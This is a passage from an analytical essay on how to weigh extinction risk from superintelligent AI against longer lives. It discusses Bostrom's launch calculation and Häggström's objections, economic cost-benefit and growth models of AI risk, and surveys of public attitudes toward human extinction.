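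The critic adds that anyone who cares at all about later generations should consider the original gamble worse than this bargain, because the bargain's 250 million survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble would probably leave no one. If the bargain is monstrous, the gamble hardly seems acceptable.

Bostrom replied that the simple rule was meant only to show when a launch raises life expectancy, not to identify an acceptable risk, and that his later models include some of what it omits. The critic answered that those models have the same problem with different numbers. The critic seems right, because a launch at a risk of 18.6% corresponds to killing almost one person in five for the benefit of the others, and few people would accept that either.

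Bostrom also suggested that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to advance. This distinction is plausible for someone who fails to prevent a launch, but less so for the developers, who would knowingly do something that might kill everyone.

His remaining reply is that the bargain leads to radically unequal outcomes, while in the gamble everyone either lives or dies together. An egalitarian could prefer the gamble for that reason. The same preference made extinction perfectly fair in the example of Ruth and Sam, and it has the same awkward implication that killing the survivors too would make the outcome more equal. Equality may explain part of people's horror at the bargain, but it would have to outweigh humanity's entire future to make the gamble the better choice.

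### Earlier generations could have reasoned the same way

A critic of the paper objects that its reasoning would also have justified earlier generations in risking everything for a slim chance of immortality, and would probably have led to extinction long ago. People have always died, so every generation could have argued that it had little to lose.

Suppose each generation has 30 years left on average and can try a procedure with a 1% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 94% chance of doing nothing. Trying it raises life expectancy from 30 years to about 42, so a generation that considers only its own members will try it. If it does nothing, the next generation will try it for the same reason. After twenty generations, there is a 59% chance that humanity has died out and only a 12% chance that anyone has achieved long life. Each generation has done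 what was best for its own members, but most of the people who might have lived in later generations never exist.

Someone who counts only the living can reply that these later people have no claim on the first generation, and that no alchemist ever had a real 1% chance of success. The second point is historically fair, and if anything sets the present apart, it is that superintelligence might actually work. But the problem with the principle remains, because on this view a medieval generation with a real chance would have been right to gamble, even though nobody alive today would then have existed. People who find that unacceptable have a reason to give *F* a substantial value.

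Bostrom replied to this critic that philosophers often work out what follows from a position without endorsing it, as he had done for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He proposed treating the person-affecting view as one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which moral theories have influence in proportion to their plausibility. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about their living citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The critic accepted this but thought it irrelevant, because caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. Plans for storing nuclear waste over centuries suggest that governments are not indifferent.

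### What people want, and who should decide

Life-years leave out much of what living people care about. People may want their children to flourish and humanity to continue, or they may not want to live in a world they no longer understand. Bostrom considers how people's concern for one another would affect the timing of an AI launch. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might prefer an earlier one for hers, so he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand their world better. He leaves the wish for humanity to continue to a separate analysis of extinction risk, though on Scheffler's account the living also have a stake in humanity's survival.

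In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks that most people's preferences are nothing like those in Bostrom's model. He expects that if people were asked what risk of death in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would reject even 1%. A defender of the model could reply that people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls that paternalism, and he is unwilling to accept it when it comes with a 95% chance that everyone dies. In some of Bostrom's tables, immediate launch is still optimal at that level of risk.

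Häggström also objects to the paper's restriction to existing people. He calls it "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom present reckless advice as the mere result of a calculation. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they put off until later. The restriction is clear in the paper's title and introduction, but it is missing from the conclusion that surgery is "the appropriate analogy", which readers could easily take as a verdict on the whole question.

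Häggström's main demand is informed consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would be too much to ask, because it would amount to a permanent ban. He instead proposes that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom does not mention consent. The omission is conspicuous in the heart patient analogy, because a surgeon needs the patient's agreement however good the odds are. When another critic raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that one can analyse a patient's options to inform the decision without claiming the right to make it. He added that processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate will probably determine what happens with AI, so it is useful to know which outcomes would serve which interests.

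That reply defends the analysis but doesn't give anyone permission to act on it. A worldwide vote would do more to justify acting, but a serious problem would remain. A majority can consent to risks for itself, but it is not obvious that it can consent for those who vote against. A patient can avoid the risks of an operation by refusing it, but the young woman who would rather wait cannot opt out of a launch that her grandparents' generation has voted for. Children, who have the most years to lose, could not vote.

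## What cost-benefit analysis and growth models find

When officials decide whether a crash barrier or a pollution limit is worth its cost, they estimate how much the people affected would pay to be safer. Economists have applied the same method to extinction, usually counting only people alive now or adding a modest allowance for later generations.

### The price of a small risk

Suppose 10,000 drivers each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on a dangerous road this year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. This total is the value of a statistical life, the amount people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death that together prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $11.8 million for 2021.

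Economists obtain such figures by asking people in surveys or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require to do a dangerous job. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) reports that most estimates lie between 3 and 10 times what a person earns or consumes in a lifetime. Until the 1970s, economists mostly used the victim's lost earnings instead (Greaves, 2014, *The social disvalue of premature deaths*). That method ignored the victim's own interest in staying alive.

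The value of a statistical life already reflects that everyone dies, because people who pay to reduce their risk of death are paying for the rest of an ordinary life. If that value is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, each of those years is worth an average of $250,000. The $10 million is roughly a price for the loss that the deprivation account describes.

### Why the measure strains when the risk is large

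Martin and Pindyck stress that this price applies only to small changes in risk. A formula from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows how quickly it fails for larger ones. Let *c* be a person's yearly consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and let a year of life be worth 7 − 1/*c* to them, with death worth zero. At today's consumption a year is worth 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Someone offered higher consumption for the rest of their life in return for an immediate risk of death, *x*, breaks even when

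(1 − *x*)(7 − 1/*c*) = 6.

To accept a 1% risk, they would need 6.5% more consumption. To accept a 10% risk, they would need their consumption to triple, far more than the 65% increase that multiplying by ten would suggest. No amount of extra consumption could compensate them for a risk above one in seven.

Martin and Pindyck expect people to pay much more than the value of a statistical life to avoid certain death. People might demand that much in compensation, but they could not pay it, because the average estimate of the value of a statistical life is already seven times a person's lifetime consumption. The same problem arises for whole countries. At $14.2 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans would be worth about 150 times the country's annual GDP.

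Martin and Pindyck also describe a "dead anyway" effect, in which a person who is likely to die soon will pay more for safety because she probably won't be alive to spend the money she saves. If money is worthless to her after death, she will pay twice as much for a small cut in risk when she has a 50% chance of dying this year as when she is otherwise safe, even though she has no more to lose by dying.

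In *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) takes this as a reason not to measure the harm of a risk in money. A 10% risk of death is exactly ten times as bad as a 1% risk, but the compensation people require rises much faster than that, so Broome compares money to a measuring rod that keeps changing length. He thinks economists started pricing risks instead of deaths to avoid the absurd result that a bridge could never be worth building if its construction was sure to kill one worker, since no sum may be enough to compensate a person for certain death. As Greaves summarises Broome's complaint, pricing risks makes a project's cost depend on whether planners know who will die, even if the number of deaths is the same.

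Broome would count years of life, adjusted for how well they go. Extending a person's life by a few weeks would then count for much less than extending it by decades. He sets aside any value the human species has beyond the wellbeing of its members, so this measure may not capture everything bad about extinction.

An extinction risk of 1% is small for each person, so its size causes little trouble for the formula. The bigger problem is that economists estimate the price from deaths that leave other people alive. Greaves objects that the usual figures ignore effects on others, including bereavement, lost family income and the food and space that a death frees for everyone else. She argues that, unless the world is underpopulated, the social cost of a premature death is probably well below current estimates. But her reason for lowering the figure does not apply to extinction, which leaves nobody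 to use the freed resources. A driver deciding how much to spend on a safer car can assume that her children will survive her and inherit her savings. She would probably pay more to avoid an equal risk of dying along with them.

### What prevention is worth

Shulman and Thornley apply the standard method to what they call global catastrophes, events that kill at least five billion people. They take their probabilities mainly from Toby Ord's 2020 estimates. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over a hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the same period at 5%. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 17%. At a constant rate, that is 1.85% per decade.

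The world has fewer than nine billion people, so such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. Over the same period, 6.45% of Americans now alive will die in other ways. The gap is smaller in years of life, because ordinary deaths come mostly in old age. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, the average American has about 44 years left. If people who die of other causes lose 15 years on average, the expected loss of life-years from these catastrophes is nearly half that from all other causes combined.

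The estimate could be too high or too low. Shulman and Thornley count every existential catastrophe from AI as billions of deaths, though such a catastrophe might leave people alive but powerless. But they leave out engineered pandemics that would kill billions and from which humanity would recover.

They propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in four steps:

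1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
4. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion.

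The programme's benefits therefore exceed its costs even if the analysis gives no weight to future generations or to anyone outside the United States. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions very cautious. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weakest part of the calculation is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the ways the next decade might go. This is plausible, but no direct evidence supports it. The cautious version is also sensitive to the value assigned to a healthy year of life. At $100,000, the benefit is $412 billion, which barely exceeds the cost. At $50,000, a figure American health researchers have often used, the programme as a whole fails the cost-benefit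 test, although parts of it may still pass.

The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it rests on a kind of disaster that has happened before. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

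Martin and Pindyck reach a similarly large figure by a different method. They calculate that people would give up more than 10% of consumption, now and permanently, to avert major pandemics. The figure is this high partly because the separate danger of economic collapse makes people more willing to pay for protection against pandemics. Their model is less suited to extinction. Every living person contributes a negative number to total welfare, so an empty world would score best if they did not use the value of a statistical life to convert deaths from catastrophes into losses.

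### What newer risk estimates change

Ord's figures are six years old. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that in March 2026 the forecast on the website Metaculus was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, the median answer was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The respondents already worked on such risks, so they were likely to give high estimates.

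The table assumes that Shulman and Thornley's programme would remove about a twentieth of the risk, whatever its size, as in their cautious case. The final column uses the current value of $14.2 million per life and a 3% discount rate. For comparison, the programme would cost up to $400 billion.

| Source of the estimate | Risk per decade | Benefit, cautious assumptions | Benefit, standard assumptions |
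|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 1.85% | $646 billion | $1.9 trillion |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | 0.7% | $240 billion | $720 billion |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 3.8% | $1.3 trillion | $4 trillion |

Using the Metaculus figure, the programme passes the standard test but fails the most cautious one. That figure leaves out catastrophes that would kill five billion people without bringing humanity close to extinction. A reader who thinks the risk is ten times lower still would have to reject the whole programme. Some forecasters think the risk is that low. According to a comment on the survey, estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 in a 2022 tournament ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

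The timing of the risk matters as much as its total. Shulman and Thornley spread the risk evenly over a century, but Metaculus forecasters now expect AI that can do all economically valuable work by about 2032. If all of Ord's 10% risk from AI fell within the next twenty years, AI alone would pose a risk of about 5% per decade.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, used too low a threshold for harm to be relevant here. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050, but an event qualified if it killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. Shulman and Thornley's threshold is 5 billion deaths.

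### How much to spend on AI safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins by calculating that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity. He does not claim this was the right amount.

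How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, a total of about 1.6 years of GDP, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

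Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the rest, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar of safety research removes, so the average largely reflects the ranges Jones chose. The conclusion that substantial spending is justified depends less on those ranges. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

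These results count only people now alive. If Jones adds future generations equal in number to the present population, the best amount in his main example rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley would instead let governments pay to benefit future generations to the extent that living people want them to. They suggest refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation after a disaster, which would do little for most people alive today.

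### How much risk greater wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones had asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the potential benefits of AI. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as people run it, but each year of running it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times annual consumption. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption of about $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, and they should stop running AI when it reaches ten.

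How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of one more dollar, and people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never start.

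Poorer people would accept more risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption. They would run the AI for a while even at a 2% annual risk, which the average American would refuse.

In Jones's fuller model, the risk of extinction comes only once, when AI is launched, and the choice is between using AI and never using it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction.

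| γ | Growth rises to 10% | Growth rises to 10% and mortality halves | Unlimited wealth at once | Unlimited wealth and mortality halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, unlimited wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points compared with 10% growth, while halving mortality raises it by 24 points. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. A comfortable person gains little from more consumption, but a second century of life can be worth nearly as much as the first. His equations imply that halving mortality would justify a risk of about 26% even if AI did not increase growth.

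With γ at 2 and unlimited wealth, giving more weight to the future through a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if mortality halves. In the second case, every later generation would also live longer, and because births continue at the same rate, the population would grow faster for ever. This result depends heavily on assuming that the choice is now or never. If people could wait fifty years for a safer launch, later generations would still get nearly all of the benefit. Jones acknowledges that delay may be better when it reduces the risk.

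He also points out that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should choose lower limits than those in the table.

### Extinction in 196 years

Growiec and Prettner consider a delayed extinction as well as an immediate one. Their planner can keep AI from taking control of the economy, in which case consumption grows by 1.75% a year and humanity survives. Or the planner can allow a takeover that makes consumption grow by 30% a year until everyone dies on a known date. With a discount rate of 3% and γ at 1.5, the planner accepts the takeover only if extinction is at least 196 years away.

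As with the asteroid due in 150 years, a presentist would ignore an extinction that far off unless AI lengthened lives. Growiec and Prettner's planner counts later generations, but at a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after year 196 makes up only about 0.3% of the value of an endless future. At 1%, extinction would have to be at least 613 years away.

The table shows how the answer changes with γ. The final column is not in the paper but follows from its equations.

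| γ | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years | anything short of certainty | 3 |
| 1 | 42 years | 45% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% | 430 |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% | 47,000 |

Growiec and Prettner's text gives the acceptable immediate risk for γ = 1.5 as 0.0028%, but their table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.

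The final column casts doubt on this planner's caution. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living. With γ at 1.5, people are then so close to the best possible life that even enormous wealth would barely improve their lives. A year of life is then worth 430 years' consumption, about 70 times what American agencies assume. If a year of life were worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's model, the same planner would accept extinction after 63 years, or an immediate extinction risk of about 16%.

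Growiec and Prettner's broader conclusion is that the world spends far too little on making AI safe. It does not depend on this assumption, since Jones reaches the same conclusion with the usual value of life. Growiec and Prettner also warn that a few politicians and heads of AI companies who are unusually willing to take risks may make the decision. The choice would then reflect a much lower risk aversion (γ) than most people have.

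### Why the same method advises both caution and gambling

Jones's two papers seem to conflict, since one recommends spending several per cent of GDP to reduce a 1% risk of extinction and the other accepts a risk of nearly 30%. Bostrom's limit of 97% and Shulman and Thornley's advice differ even more, although both calculations count mainly people now alive.

The difference is in the cost of safety. For someone with 40 years left, each worth $250,000, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 0.4 expected years, worth $100,000. If her share of the cost is $20,000, she should pay it. Her mortality matters only because it limits her possible loss to 40 years.

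Now suppose she is offered Bostrom's launch, which has a 10% risk of killing everyone and gives her 1,400 years of life if it works. Refusing would make her safer too, but it would reduce her expected years of life from 1,260 to 40. Ordinary death slightly reduced the value of prevention in the first case, but here it is the main reason to take the risk.

The two pieces of advice are compatible. If she intends to accept the launch, she loses 14 expected years for each percentage point of risk instead of 0.4, so she has far more reason to pay for safety research beforehand. The consistent policy is to spend heavily on making the system safer and then launch it. Safety and launching conflict when the system can be made safer only by waiting, because some people will die during the delay.

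Most extinction risks involve no such trade-off, because preventing a pandemic or an asteroid strike does not require anyone to give up a longer life. Even for AI, wealth alone would not justify a large gamble if γ is 2 or more. The high limits depend on extra years of life that people could not get more safely.

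## What experiments and surveys show about people's judgments

Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars and predicted that most people would disagree with him about which difference was greater. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested that prediction on members of the British and American public (*The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 2019).

### Parfit's question put to the public

Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations, and his 99% with 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then judged whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between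 80% and 100% dying.

As Parfit expected, most participants did not choose the step to extinction. It was chosen by 50 of the 213 British participants who answered this question (23%) and by 19% of the American sample.

The researchers randomly assigned other participants to one of four altered versions. In the first, the catastrophes killed zebras instead of people. In the second, they left people alive but unable to have children. The third kept the human deaths and added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. The last described a future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach unless it went extinct. The table gives the share who chose the step to extinction in each version. The Oxford students and the people devoted to reducing existential risk saw only two of the versions.

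| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Catastrophe sterilises people | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Kills people, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Kills people, with a wonderful future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

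These percentages exclude participants who ranked the outcomes in some other order. Those participants made up 17% of the British sample in the original version but 34% of the Oxford students. Some of the students may have thought it worse to live through a near-extinction than for everyone to die.

A person can also give the future a great deal of weight and still choose the first difference, between no catastrophe and the smaller one. With 8.3 billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe kills about 6.6 billion, and extinction kills another 1.7 billion. Someone who counts deaths and adds the loss of the future will choose the second difference only if they consider that loss at least as bad as about 5 billion deaths. Someone who considers it as bad as 4 billion deaths would still choose the first, as most respondents did.

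### Deaths or the lost future

Schubert and colleagues suspected that people focus on the victims and overlook what would have come later. They tested the first idea with the zebra and sterilisation versions, and the second with the reminder.

The zebra version should weaken people's feelings for the victims, and the share choosing extinction nearly doubled in both countries. But people may also apply a different standard to animals. Someone who thinks no human being can replace another might still care about zebras mainly as a species, and so find the loss of the last fifth especially bad for a reason that does not apply to humans.

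The sterilisation scenario comes closer to separating extinction from early death, because everyone now alive lives on and dies in the ordinary way. If the deaths alone explained the original result, removing them should have led most people to choose the step to extinction, but fewer than half of the British participants did. Among Americans, the rise from 19% to 29% was just short of statistical significance. One likely reason is that forced sterility still harms the living. Four times as many people lose the chance to have children in the first step as in the step to extinction, so a respondent who considers only that loss will choose the first.

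The reminder had a larger effect, but it added information as well as directing attention. Participants read that humanity could have a long future and that survivors of the smaller catastrophe might recover, neither of which was in the original version. Anyone who assumed that a world without four-fifths of its people would never recover had a good reason to choose the first difference. Some participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint about which answer the researchers thought important.

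In the last version, humanity is certain to recover and everyone is much happier than people are today. Two-thirds of the American participants and three-quarters of the British participants agreed with Parfit in this case. This fits the responses of a separate sample of 183 Americans in the same research. On average, they expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected it to be better considered extinction worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51. Many people apparently judge how bad extinction would be by how good they expect the future to be, much as Mogensen does.

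The 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk did not need such a description to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this view may be a key motive for working to prevent extinction. Involvement in that work could also have led people to the view, because the study recruited them through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where many had probably already come across Parfit's argument.

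### Philosophers' claims about common intuition

Philosophers often support a premise, such as Narveson's slogan, by saying that most people find it obvious, and a survey can check that. Schubert and colleagues asked the 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better"). People who firmly accept neutrality should choose 1 or close to it, but the average answer was 4.5. Neutrality therefore does not seem to be a nearly universal intuition, although some respondents may have been thinking of the happiness a new person brings to others.

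Scheffler predicted that people would see universal infertility as a catastrophe worse, in some respects, than their own mortality. The sterilisation version provides weak evidence against this, since most respondents considered the step from 80% to 100% infertility the smaller of the two. The evidence is weak because respondents were comparing two disasters from the outside, while Scheffler was describing how people would feel about their work and lives if no children were being born.

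Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found more support for the idea that people care about what humanity passes on. When they gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction might be bad, the most popular were the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. On average, participants considered even a painless extinction bad, though they thought a painful one would be worse. Someone with an equivalence view could also consider a painless extinction bad, since it can still cut eight billion lives short.

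Such data are harder to use for deciding who is right. A supporter of Parfit can say that people in the original version forgot about the future, while a person-affecting theorist can say that the reminder led people to count a loss that nobody suffers. Both explanations fit the rise from 23% to 50%. But half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans still chose the first difference after reading the reminder, and forgetfulness doesn't explain their answers well.

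Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to choose the step to extinction. They suggest that careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view. But the question about extinction, unlike the puzzles, has no correct answer that everyone accepts once they see it. Good puzzle-solvers could be better at noticing the long-term consequences without being better judges of how much those consequences matter.

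These results matter even to philosophers who rely on intuition. If reading a short paragraph can double the number of people who share a judgment, then how many people agreed beforehand is little evidence of whether the judgment is correct.

### Where extinction ranks among other aims

Coleman and colleagues ran five studies between 2022 and 2024, four in the United States and one in China. In three of them, the researchers asked participants whether extinction within about a century would be good or bad. Between 66% and 70% thought it would be bad, between 6% and 9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither.

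How much priority people give to preventing human extinction depends heavily on how they are asked. Of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The group's median answer was that the world should spend 11% of its income on this, and its median guess for current spending was 2%. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight aims, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

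The two aims most directly concerned with ordinary deaths, healthcare and car crashes, ranked first and last. The ranking therefore gives little support to the idea that people put ordinary deaths as such ahead of extinction, or the reverse. Extinction's sixth place is also an average of very different answers. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.7, compared with the 2.3 expected if people had ranked it at random, so many participants must have placed it near the top and many near the bottom.

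Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. The median answer among the 185 Americans was 30%, while their median estimate of the actual chance was 5%. Among the 143 Chinese participants, the figures were 40% and 15%. In the American group, 71% set the threshold above their own estimate, which implies that, by their own standard, extinction should not be the highest priority. Since 63% had agreed that it should be, at least a third of the group must have contradicted themselves.

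Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a similar gap in a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Nearly all of the 27% ranked at least two other issues higher.

Coleman and colleagues tried to close this gap in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority. The researchers expected this to make the much larger stakes of extinction more vivid. It lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants then divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five current problems, such as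 healthcare and homelessness, the two groups' answers were almost the same.

In the second experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. They practised on examples and were then told to apply the method to extinction. Their priorities did not differ from those of untrained participants either. The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so more of them thought extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority.

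Data from two experiments by Coleman and colleagues give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Both experiments used the same scale, from −3 (strongly favouring a current problem) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention). The comparison group in the first experiment averaged +0.5, whereas untrained participants in the second averaged −0.7. People in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would kill everyone if it materialised, and people in the second had just estimated the probability of extinction themselves. The samples also differed, so the order of the questions may not fully explain the difference, but at more than a point it is much larger than the effect of either intervention.

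The researchers acknowledge that people's preference for those already alive might explain why current problems rank so high, and that they did not examine this preference closely. They also mention that some people may think extinction is inevitable and see little point in delaying it. None of these experiments tested whether people care less about extinction because they expect to die anyway.

### What risk people would accept for longer lives

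*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians in which half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe from AI in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. The question was about catastrophe, which need not mean extinction. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask directly what risk of extinction people would accept in return for cures or longer lives, and this one comes nearest.

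If it did mean that everyone would die, the refusal would be hard to explain by life expectancy. On Bostrom's simple rule, 20 extra years are worth any risk below 33% to a person with 40 years left. If the rule also counts later generations, someone who refused a 1% risk would have to value those generations at more than 1,900 life-years per person now alive, nearly fifty times the years they have left. Some respondents may care about posterity that much, but it seems likelier that many doubted they would receive the benefits or objected to anyone risking everybody's lives. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

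Häggström had guessed that most people would reject a 1% risk even for a chance to live to 1,000. The Australian result comes close to supporting his guess, since half refused a smaller reward, but more people might have accepted if offered a much longer life.

Noetel reports that 80% of respondents to the same survey would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. At present death rates, about 8% of people now alive would die during those ten years. If AI would greatly lengthen the lives of everyone who survived its launch, the average person's chance of benefiting would fall from 95% to about 92%, so people who cared only about their own lifespan should narrowly oppose the delay. However, Noetel does not mention longer lives as something the delay would postpone, and respondents may not have had this benefit in mind. A majority also supported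 50-year delays, even though many of them would die before such a delay ended.

People do seem to want the longer life in Bostrom's calculation. *my hobby running deranged surveys* describes a series of American polls that a blogger began in early 2025. In these polls, 66% would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds later, and 14% would not. Support depended on how people would get a longer life, since only 27% favoured having their bodies preserved after death for later revival. Only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one. The blogger never asked people to weigh living forever against building such AI. These were inexpensive online polls, and the blogger warns that wording can change the answers substantially.

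The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that, in the same month, most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Neither result measures how much risk people would accept, since a worried person may still accept some.

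On Bostrom's model, the old and the ill should accept more risk than the young and healthy. Noetel's article can't confirm this because it doesn't break down its results by age or health. The closest evidence on age is a 2023 YouGov poll, in which 62% of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. Part of the gap came from different forecasts, since 30% of the younger group and 13% of the older one thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years. The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods, which most older people would not live through. That pattern fits the limited-loss reading of "we all die anyway", but people who are less concerned about extinction may still be unwilling to risk it for a cure.
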